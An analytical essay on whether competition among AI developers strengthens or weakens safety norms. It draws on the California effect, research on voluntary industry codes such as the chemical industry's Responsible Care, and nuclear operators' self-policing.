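*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains how the effect works. A large market bars products that fall short of its standard, so foreign manufacturers redesign theirs to keep selling there. Making one version for every market is then cheaper than making two, and a stricter rule at home would raise costs for domestic rivals that have not yet redesigned their products. The exporters therefore have two reasons to lobby their own government for the stricter rule.

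In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the US and could already build cars that met its tougher emission limits. The German government, which was also alarmed about acid rain, pressed the European Community to tighten its standards. The carmakers' position strengthened the government's support for the change, and the tighter standards gave the carmakers an advantage over some European competitors, at least for a while.

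The broader evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Greenhill and colleagues found a similar pattern for workers' rights, which depended on whom a country traded with rather than how much it traded. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined the cost of pollution control across US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The effect may hold for cars but not for environmental policy in general.

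AI meets some of Vogel's conditions. Frontier developers can hardly abandon the California market, and a company gains nothing by writing a second, laxer safety framework for the rest of the country. But safeguards are easier to vary, because an AI company can give some customers a model with fewer restrictions by changing its settings, whereas a carmaker needs different parts to build a more polluting car. Developers can readily treat customers differently, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos for months.

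Anthropic has also behaved much as the German carmakers did. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. He says supporting SB 53 was politically perilous, so commercial advantage need not have been the motive. A rule can raise standards whatever its sponsor's motive, but a sponsor may favour the rules that suit it best. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, has warned that large AI companies could use safety to obtain rules in their own favour, according to a Korean report (Jeong, 2026).

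The comparison with cars is weakest on what the standard requires. An emission limit sets a maximum that an inspector can measure at the tailpipe, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide how strict its own framework is, so a careless rival can comply with little effort. Perkins and Neumayer note that voluntary environmental codes have also spread through trade, even though research typically finds that they do little or nothing to improve their members' environmental performance.

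### Imitation or a common cause

The spread of safety frameworks is the main evidence for a race to the top. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that after Anthropic published the first one, "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic later named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having done so that quickly. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at four of nine developers.

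Even the quick followers may not have been imitating Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's strategy, suggests that the three frameworks could have developed in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Some of the ideas may also be older than Anthropic, since Amodei and his six co-founders came from OpenAI and about fourteen OpenAI researchers followed them. The order of events could help distinguish between these explanations.

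| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | One company adopts a practice that no law requires. Its closest competitors for staff and customers follow first, and copy its peculiarities. | Rivals were already drafting the same practice before the first company announced it. |
| Shared regulation | Companies act at about the same time, around a new law or an official request. Those beyond its reach do not. | Most companies act long before governments show any interest. |
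| Shared staff | A company adopts the practice soon after hiring people who worked on it elsewhere. | Companies that hired no such people adopt it just as quickly. |

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53, so that law cannot have required the first frameworks. Companies may still have been preparing for regulation they expected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks only a few months after Anthropic, so they could also have started work before its announcement. Dated internal drafts would be better evidence of when each company started than publication dates are.

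The law may be part of the race to the top for later adopters, rather than a separate explanation for their frameworks. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks helped inform the laws in California and New York, and Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation. If so, a company that wrote its framework only because California required one was still responding indirectly to Anthropic's example.

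*Two Anthropics* proposes a different test, comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged that capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. A later example fits that judgement. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and its developer, Z.ai, is one of the four companies without a framework. The test shows whether safety practices are keeping up, but not why they spread. Rivals could imitate Anthropic's precautions faithfully and still copy its capabilities faster.

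Embedded evaluators should be a better test than safety frameworks of whether developers copy their rivals' safety practices, because no US state required embedded evaluators when Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. But the White House accord that AI companies signed the same month recommended similar steps, so a rival that took such steps that autumn might have been following Anthropic, the government or both.

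## The view that it depends on penalties and a shared reputation

Supporters of a third view think that competition has no fixed effect on safety norms. Two industries can compete equally hard, and one may keep its standards while the other lets them weaken, because firms in the first can see what their rivals do and penalize those that break the standards. Most of the research behind this view concerns pollution and industrial accidents, since chemical companies and others wrote voluntary codes long before AI developers did.

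### Sanctions or peer pressure

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe a dispute about whether firms will keep to a code that carries no explicit sanctions. Many economists think they won't, because adverse selection and moral hazard will undermine the code. Other scholars reply that firms respond to three informal forces as well as to formal punishment.

Coercive forces put pressure on a firm without formally punishing it. An association can publish the names of members that fall behind, or compare members' results at a private meeting of chief executives, where embarrassment may be enough to make a firm improve. A board member of the US chemical industry's association described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association considered shaming its most effective tool.

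Normative forces change what managers want. If a code requires a chemical plant to consult its neighbours, managers may find this a chore at first, but after doing it for years they may come to see the neighbours' safety as part of their job. They would then keep consulting them even if nobody was watching.

Mimetic forces lead firms to copy one another. Members learn at workshops what has worked elsewhere, and they can use the code as a manual. This works best when a practice also benefits the firm that adopts it. A factory has reason to copy a rival's method for wasting less solvent, but learning how to take a precaution doesn't give it a reason to pay for one that protects only strangers.

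If the informal forces are strong enough, members of a program should improve faster than other firms, and the worst performers should improve most, because they have the most to learn and face the most pressure. If a code needs sanctions, members may improve more slowly than outsiders, because membership shields them from criticism. King and Lenox tested these predictions on Responsible Care, the program the chemical industry began in 1989, and their results favoured the economists' view that a code needs sanctions.

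Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, compares four trade associations' programs using data on more than 4,000 US firms. Some programs attracted the more polluting firms in their industries. The programs that avoided this had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programs are too few to rule out other explanations, but the pattern is what the economists would expect.

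### The smoke screen

A code without sanctions may even make matters worse. When firms have no shared code, they respond to public criticism in different ways, which helps outsiders judge which ones are careful. Once they all adopt the same code, it hides these differences, acting as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection lasts only as long as outsiders find it hard to see how members behave.

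Government programs can have the same weakness. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes the Climate Challenge Program, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities in which some firms achieved substantial results while others cooperated only symbolically. The paper quotes earlier research which found that most voluntary agreements had no explicit way to punish symbolic members, and sometimes no way even to identify them.

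AI safety frameworks could become a smoke screen too. Anthropic's framework set the company apart in 2023 because no other developer had one. Now that California requires every large developer to publish a framework, having one is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* sets out three conditions under which membership of a program can still be informative. Joining must leave a careless firm worse off and a careful firm better off. Somebody credible, usually an independent auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for example by choosing whose products to buy.

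### Reputation as a commons

In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett argued that a shared reputation, which they called a reputation commons, can be damaged much like a shared fishing lake. If one boat takes too many fish, everyone who fishes there loses.

Share prices provide some evidence of this. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls by Ford and Chrysler, in which General Motors lost more value than the company recalling its cars. They also studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. In the early 1980s, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% over five days. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, the average loss rose to about 1.1% for the rest of the decade. A disaster can therefore increase the harm that one firm's later accidents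 do to its rivals.

Governments can also penalize a whole industry for harm that only some of its companies caused. When US officials could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. A legislature that could not tell careful AI developers from careless ones might likewise restrict them all.

Even a careful firm therefore has a reason to watch its rivals, help them improve and press for common rules.

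An overfished lake recovers only if people catch fewer fish, but firms can repair their industry's reputation without changing their conduct, as Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. If advertising or lobbying is cheaper than safety work, a shared reputation may encourage firms to cooperate on those instead.

### Free riders and firms that break ranks

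A shared reputation also tempts firms to free ride. Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a program and whether they do the work:

| | Stays outside the program | Joins the program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Loner | Leader |
| Does not do the work | Free rider | Laggard |

Leaders are often large firms with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they carry on even though others take advantage of them. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta acted as a loner when it delayed its Muse agent.

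An association can expel laggards, but it can't expel free riders, because they never joined. Lenox suggests that leaders can ask the government to make the code compulsory. They can also try to "privatize the reputation commons", which means persuading the public to trust only the program's members.

A single firm may try something similar by presenting itself as better than its rivals. Yue and Ingram note that a company can look better when compared with worse firms, but will struggle to maintain a good reputation if the public thinks badly of the whole industry. An AI developer that calls its rivals reckless may win recruits but also convince voters that nobody should be building such systems.

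Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, describe how a forestry company in British Columbia split from the rest of its industry. The province's forestry firms had at first responded to environmentalists together, with joint advertising and a lobby group called the Forest Alliance. MacMillan Bloedel, the largest firm and the protesters' main target, came to feel that it was fighting on the whole industry's behalf. Its managers began secret talks with their critics in 1994, and in 1998 the company announced that it would phase out clear-cutting, the felling of all the trees in an area. The chief executive was willing to be an outcast among other chief executives, and the Forest Alliance criticised the move.

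The company gained only a brief respite, and within six months environmentalists were again campaigning against the whole industry. MacMillan Bloedel and five other firms then worked with environmental groups on a new approach to logging, which the province eventually made binding on every forestry company. MacMillan Bloedel helped to raise the standard under pressure from campaigners and customers, although its peers had wanted it to keep to the old one. Firms that can police one another can therefore use that power to keep a standard low.

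### How many firms need to comply

An agreement can survive free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models an industry whose firms must all pay a pollution tax unless their total emissions fall to a target. Firms that take part share the necessary reduction equally, and the rest do nothing.

In their example, a firm that emits *e* units earns a profit of 100 − (10 − *e*)². Without any policy, it emits 10 units and earns 100. Dawson and Segerson use two firms, but ten make the pattern clearer. Suppose the regulator wants to reduce the ten firms' total emissions from 100 units to 80. A tax of 4 per unit would lead each firm to emit 8 units and leave it with 64 after tax. If some of the firms meet the target voluntarily, the profits are:

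| Firms that comply | Units each one cuts | Profit of a complying firm | Profit of a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 96 | (no free riders) |
| 5 | 4 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 56 | 100 |

Three firms would not meet the target alone, because they would earn 56 each, less than the 64 the tax would leave them. Four firms would meet it and earn 75 each. If one of the four left, the agreement would collapse and that firm's profit would fall to 64. If five firms complied, any one of them could leave without ending the agreement and earn 100. The only stable agreement therefore has four members and six free riders.

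Every firm does better under this agreement than under the tax, but the reduction costs more. The four firms give up a total of 100 in profit, whereas ten firms sharing the work would give up only 40. The agreement may also never take effect, because no firm will comply if it expects the other nine to refuse.

The threat of the tax keeps firms in the agreement, so the result depends on firms believing the threat and knowing how many defections would trigger the tax. Dawson and Segerson also assume that firms that join will do their share. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, object that somebody has to enforce even a voluntary agreement, and that enforcement costs money.

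The result only partly applies to AI. Four firms can make up for six polluters because only total emissions matter. But if one developer releases a model that helps terrorists build a weapon, extra testing by its rivals cannot undo the harm. A critical number of careful developers might persuade legislators to hold off on legislation, yet still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can forestall a law when consumers who want stricter rules must pay to organise and lobby for them. Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 to consumers and the campaign would cost them 10. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth 20, the law would add only 10, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so consumers have no reason to campaign. Consumers can gain because they get much of the protection without paying for a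 campaign.

The easier it is to campaign, the more voluntary measures firms have to offer. Consistent with this, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members. But voluntary measures are worth less to the public if firms can withdraw them once the campaign has disbanded. AI developers could do this, because they can lawfully rewrite their safety frameworks.

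### Bankers who policed one another

Yue and Ingram think direct competitors can protect a shared reputation by changing their conduct. Their main example is the New York Clearing House Association, which banks founded in 1853 to settle payments among themselves. Depositors could not easily tell a sound bank from a weak one, so trouble at a few banks could cause runs on many.

During a panic, the association lent its members certificates to use instead of cash when settling payments with one another. Borrowers paid 6% to 10% interest to the banks that lent. This rewarded banks with ample reserves and discouraged the others from borrowing more than they needed. Members had to report their condition every week, and the association could inspect their books at any time. It suspended or even expelled banks that refused to help others in a crisis.

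Yue and Ingram cite an estimate that the association reduced its members' failure rate by 56%, after accounting for differences between members and non-members. The association had only 50 to 60 members while it regulated the market, all in one city, and bankers knew enough to value each other's assets. Such close monitoring would be much harder in a global industry.

Competition still limited whom the association would protect. The association excluded trust companies, which had begun to compete with banks for deposits and loans, and refused to help them in the panic of 1907. That made the crisis significantly worse and strengthened the case for public regulation.

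### Conditions and predictions

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for an effective program, followed by impartial compliance checks and a forum for revising the rules. Antitrust law may prevent an association from punishing its members, so King adds that effective programs draw on pressure from outside organisations or the threat of regulation.

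Some of the conditions are hard to combine. The firms most likely to share a reputation sell similar products, so they are also close competitors with little reason to trust one another. Yue and Ingram report that after a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, some Californian clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but their competitors suspected a trick and the efforts failed.

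For AI developers, the third view leads to five predictions:

- A small group of firms can watch one another, and each knows that its own defection could wreck an agreement. Safety norms should therefore weaken as more developers reach the frontier.
- Shared reputation gives firms a reason to care about their rivals' conduct. Developers should push hardest for common rules after an accident that the public blames on the whole industry, and lose interest if customers learn to tell them apart.
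- When conduct is visible, a firm cannot easily comply on paper alone. Developers should keep a promise to publish a system card more reliably than a promise to test thoroughly, unless an embedded evaluator can watch the testing.
- A credible sanction makes defection expensive. Programs that expel members should attract more careful developers than programs that don't, and voluntary commitments should weaken when the threat of legislation recedes.
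- Low rivalry over the practice in question makes cooperation cheap. Developers should agree more readily to share warnings about hackers than to delay a release, because a delay can cost them the lead.

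## What Responsible Care did in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a shared code for its members, in October 1989. By its own account, the association expelled no member for breaking the code during the program's first decade. Over the same years, the government collected annual figures on toxic releases from members and non-members, so researchers could compare the two groups and test whether a shared code without penalties changes what firms do.

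### An industry with one reputation

*Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the program to a survey by Dow Canada in the early 1980s. People living within six kilometres of the company's plants had opinions about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by the rest of the industry, so Dow gained little from running its own plants well.

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, three years after an accident at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy. Several members hesitated to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, a poll showed that the public widely distrusted the industry. The association responded by making the statement a condition of membership, and its specialists later turned it into detailed codes.

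American chemical companies also shared a bad reputation. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. As in Canada, only people who lived near a plant distinguished between companies.

Nash suggests a reason in *Industry Codes of Practice*: most chemical companies sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents but seldom notices the benefits of their products. Drug companies also make hazardous chemicals, but patients experience the benefits themselves, and the drug industry saw no need for a code of its own.

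### Procedures without targets

The US association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The program had ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly and helping to clean up old waste. Its six codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. The codes contained more than 100 management practices in total.

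The codes prescribed procedures and left each firm to choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent in the results with its chief executive's signature. At first there was no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any one firm was doing. The association had a policy of expelling members that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

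Nash describes how the association gradually put more pressure on its members. In 1996, its board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee of directors, who urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned. In 2000, the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the results. Members could also invite a team to check their procedures, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team would confirm that a firm had a plan for transport accidents but not test whether the plan worked. Each firm decided who could see its report.

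The Canadian association went further, introducing outside verification in 1994 and asking one member to leave for neglecting public outreach. But Moffet and colleagues describe a dilemma over members that break the law. Keeping them could discredit the program, but if they were expelled, the other members would lose their influence over companies whose accidents would still damage the whole industry's reputation.

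### Who belonged

King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 US chemical firms, 130 of which belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to work in dirtier lines of business and to release more pollution than expected for plants of their size and type.

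This is what adverse selection would produce, but the dirtier firms may not have joined to use the code to hide their poor records. The industry's association was more than a century old when it made the code compulsory. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses data from 1988 to 2001 in which 89% of observations of member plants involved firms that had belonged to the association before the program began. So most of the dirty members had stayed in the association rather than newly joined it. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty firms into the program after 1990. They add that members may have looked worse because they reported their releases more fully.

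Lenox's comparison of four trade associations provides better evidence of adverse selection. In it, the programs that had expelled members did not attract the dirtier firms. Nash describes such enforcement by the chemical distributors' association, which adopted a code in 1991 and suspended several firms the next year for missing a deadline. In 1995 it expelled three firms that refused to let an outside company review their environmental policies, and it later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits.

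The distributors had commercial reasons to be strict. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on the firms that handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with a distributor that fell short. The distributors also preferred one common audit to a separate inspection by every supplier. The manufacturers' code was therefore lenient on the manufacturers themselves but gave distributors a reason to accept real penalties.

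### Did members pollute less?

To measure pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their releases of hazardous chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business, and combined the results into a score for each firm.

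Between 1990 and 1996, the scores of Responsible Care members improved more slowly than those of non-members. In the main model, the shortfall was a statistically significant 0.045 a year, on a scale where one unit is roughly one standard deviation in plants' releases. Over six years, that would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. But members and non-members may have differed in ways the model did not measure.

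A second model, a fixed-effects model, compares each firm with itself over time, which removes any such differences that stay constant. The estimated shortfall was 0.070, with a standard error of 0.040, so it was not statistically significant. Only the few firms that joined or left after 1990 could affect this estimate. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about saying that the program slowed its members down, but they were more confident that it had not sped them up.

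The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade from 1987. That decline alone doesn't show that Responsible Care succeeded, because most of the acceleration in reductions after 1990 came from firms outside the program. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program drew critics' attention to firms that had not joined.

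Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found two weaknesses in King and Lenox's study. Firms that struggle to cut pollution may join a program to get help, which would make the program look worse than it is. The study also estimated plant size partly from a production index that some plants filled in carelessly. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure might force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining would then cost Dow less, and if it joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, even though nobody had pressured that plant. If membership reduces pollution, releases should fall in Louisiana as well.

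Their working paper covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms. It estimates that pollution per employee was on average about 5% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the program, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 12% higher. The program may therefore have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have reduced pollution by more than 2%.

The paper's abstract gives a more striking figure, a rise of 7–9%, which comes from versions of the model that estimate the effect separately for different periods. The rise was 7% for 1990–95 and 9% for both 1990–92 and 1999–2001, but these results were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. The effect in the remaining periods was smaller and not significant.

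The version published in 2013 reports a much larger average rise of 15.1% in pollution per employee, and 15.9% in total toxicity-weighted pollution. It covers more plants (3,278) and uses a different set of factors to predict which firms would join, both of which could affect the result. The working paper's estimate also rose to 11%, still not statistically significant, when the model compared each plant with its own past instead of adjusting for the previous year's pollution. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

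An average could hide a group of firms that cut pollution while others benefited without doing so, as in Dawson and Segerson's model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group, but they estimated a statistically significant reduction in pollution in only about 1% of the yearly observations of members' plants, and a significant increase in roughly a third. The few reductions tended to be at dirtier plants, which may have learned from other members.

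Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest two ways a safety code could increase pollution. Regulators may have watched members less closely, or firms may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. Their study was not designed to test either explanation, and it can't detect benefits that spread to the whole industry, such as a cleaner technology that non-members copied.

### What else the code changed

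These studies test only one of the six codes. Nash describes 1995 interviews with 16 mid-sized member firms. Some firms said the program had led them to do little beyond documenting their existing practices, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But nearly all the firms had become more involved with their neighbours, and all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short. The interviews rely on the firms' own accounts, but they suggest that the program affected members' dealings with outsiders more than operations inside their plants.

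Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the program began than in the years after Bhopal, a benefit members had wanted from the start. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says the program raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public concern. But in a 1999 Canadian survey, people thought the industry did no better than a "fair job" of minimising risks to health and the environment.

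Moffet and colleagues report that the Canadian industry association also increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. Critics pointed to the association's prominent role in lobbying against some of the stronger powers the government had proposed for itself in a new environmental law. If investors were reassured partly because they expected fewer regulations, the program could have raised firms' value without reducing their pollution.

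### Did members have fewer accidents?

The industry's own figures look impressive. Members of the Canadian association reported a steady decline in workplace injuries and fewer, less serious transport accidents. They also reported that their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, were 63% lower in 1999 than in 1992, even though their output had grown.

But these figures lack a comparison group, and the companies they cover are not typical. Many small specialty manufacturers, for which the code would have been a heavier burden, belonged to a different association. The government was also requiring companies to report pollution, running its own voluntary programs and setting legal limits on some chemicals. Moffet and colleagues accept that Responsible Care was not the only cause of the cuts, but note that both members and outsiders thought it had helped get all members, not just a few leaders,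 to make them.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) provides a stronger test. It covers 2,963 US plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001, and counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run larger plants in more hazardous lines of business.

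To separate the program's effect from these differences, the researchers again needed a factor that influenced whether a firm joined but did not directly affect its accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm that released a lot of them would find it cheaper to comply with the program's pollution code. Equipment for capturing fumes does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the share should not directly affect accidents.

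With this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives the estimates in more detail. The rates below are per 100 members' plants per year.

| Type of accident | Number in the data | Estimated rate without the program | Estimated rate with the program |
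|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 304 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents, or accidents involving breaches of safety rules related to the codes | 212 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | Just over 100 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first two results are significant only at the 10% level, and the third is not significant. The estimated accident rates without the program are also inconsistent. The 212 accidents in the second row are a subset of the 304 in the first, so their rate cannot be higher, but the model estimates it at 6.70, compared with 4.31 for all accidents.

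Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, comparing each member's plant with a similar plant outside the program, and estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. By that estimate, the members' actual rate of 1.59 would have been 2.25 without the program, so the program would have cut accidents by a little under 30%. This method cannot correct for hidden differences between the plants, but it does not depend on the assumption about air pollutants. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the program prevented some accidents, but weak evidence that it prevented most of them.

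### Why accidents may respond when pollution does not

If both sets of results are right, Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much firms stood to gain and how much they had to spend.

An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, which costs an average of $26 million according to studies, and can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. A firm that prevents an explosion therefore keeps much of the benefit. By contrast, the law did not restrict many of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory, so a firm that released less of them would spare its neighbours some harm but might gain nothing itself.

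Safety could also be cheaper to improve than pollution. If senior managers take more interest in safety, supervisors are likely to correct more hazards, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Responsible Care was well suited to securing that interest because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and executives are less likely to pay for that to avoid embarrassment at a meeting.

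Plant managers may also have given the process safety code priority over the pollution code because the industry created the program in response to Bhopal. The difference would then reflect what members thought the program was for as well as who bore the cost.

A code without penalties may therefore help firms do what is already in their interest but they have overlooked. That would fit King and Lenox's finding that such a code is weak, because they studied a harm that fell mostly on other people. But the evidence for this contrast comes from a single study of accidents, whose estimates vary more than fourfold.

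### Outside audits after 2002

In 2002, the American association announced that members would have to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013 draft) explains that membership had become less of a distinction because government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. King gives some of the credit for the requirement to his research with Lenox, which he says the industry at first resisted. He says the association also changed the program's leadership and designed a system for disciplining firms that did not comply.

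Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that the company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, but the standard did not limit how much the company could pollute.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. They found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions, and the result held under several statistical assumptions.

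Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same method to accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms. They found that the audits had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the program prevented accidents, because the study measured only what the audits added. Serious accidents are also rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

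King takes a more favourable view. He cites a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak as evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article appeared in the year certification began, so it offers little evidence about the effect of compulsory audits.

Similar audits have produced better results elsewhere. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies which found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut their pollution more than plants without them. Responsible Care's results may have been worse because it imposed audits on all its members, whereas firms usually chose to seek ISO certification, often to satisfy their customers. By 2005, the law may also have left less for the chemical industry's code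 to improve.

### From chemicals to AI

Like the Responsible Care codes, AI safety frameworks let each company set its own targets, and the coming Illinois audits will check only whether companies follow them. The chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect such audits to reduce danger if the standards are weak.

The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests that voluntary AI norms might do the most good against failures that hurt the developer itself. A developer suffers much of the harm if thieves steal its model or if its software deletes a large customer's files, but far less if a stranger uses the model to make a weapon. Developers may therefore need only reminders and peer pressure to guard against theft, but may need penalties before they spend enough on preventing misuse.

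The chemical industry is a poor guide to AI in other ways too. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, some of them obscure, while the Future of Life Institute graded only nine AI developers, which can watch one another more easily. US nuclear operators were also few, and they kept to a common standard with a regulator backing their institute. Responsible Care was large and loosely supervised, so its failure does not show that a small program would fail.

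AI developers also share less of a reputation than chemical companies did. The public was mostly unaware of individual chemical companies, but millions of people use ChatGPT or Claude and can form separate opinions of the companies behind them. Protecting a shared reputation was one of the main reasons chemical firms created a code. That reason is weaker for AI developers, and a careful developer has more to gain by acting alone.

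The harms also differ in scale. The accident study drew on 304 accidents over 14 years, and even its most favourable result concerns events that typically killed or injured a few people. The Bhopal disaster prompted Responsible Care, but none of the research could test whether the program made another such disaster less likely. The worst outcomes that AI developers promise to prevent are disasters of that kind.

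A failing AI code would also be harder to detect. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many others. AI developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves, and no public database records the dangers of their models in a common unit. Researchers would struggle to find a comparison group, because California now requires all large developers to publish a framework.

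## How nuclear operators came to enforce standards on one another

Responsible Care relied on embarrassment among chief executives, and in its first decade it expelled nobody. The utilities that run US nuclear power plants also relied heavily on embarrassment, but within nine years of its founding, their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), helped force out the leaders of a large utility. Much of the difference is that a utility embarrassed by INPO could also face higher insurance premiums, a report to the federal regulator, and a shutdown costing millions of dollars a month.

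### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry called for strict government standards and said the industry should also set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

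Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", as Joseph Rees puts it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees argues that the utilities then united against a threat from within, "unsafe nuclear utilities". Another serious accident at any one of them might turn the public and the government against every plant in the country, so each company's investment depended on how competently the others ran their plants.

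An invented example shows how this changes the companies' interests. Suppose a $10 million repair would reduce the chance of a serious accident at one plant by one in a thousand. An accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and each of 25 other utilities $1 billion. The owner's expected saving is $2 million, so it would leave the repair undone. The industry's expected saving is $27 million, so the other utilities have good reason to insist on the repair. If the repair cost $40 million, they would have no such reason, however much harm it might spare the people living nearby.

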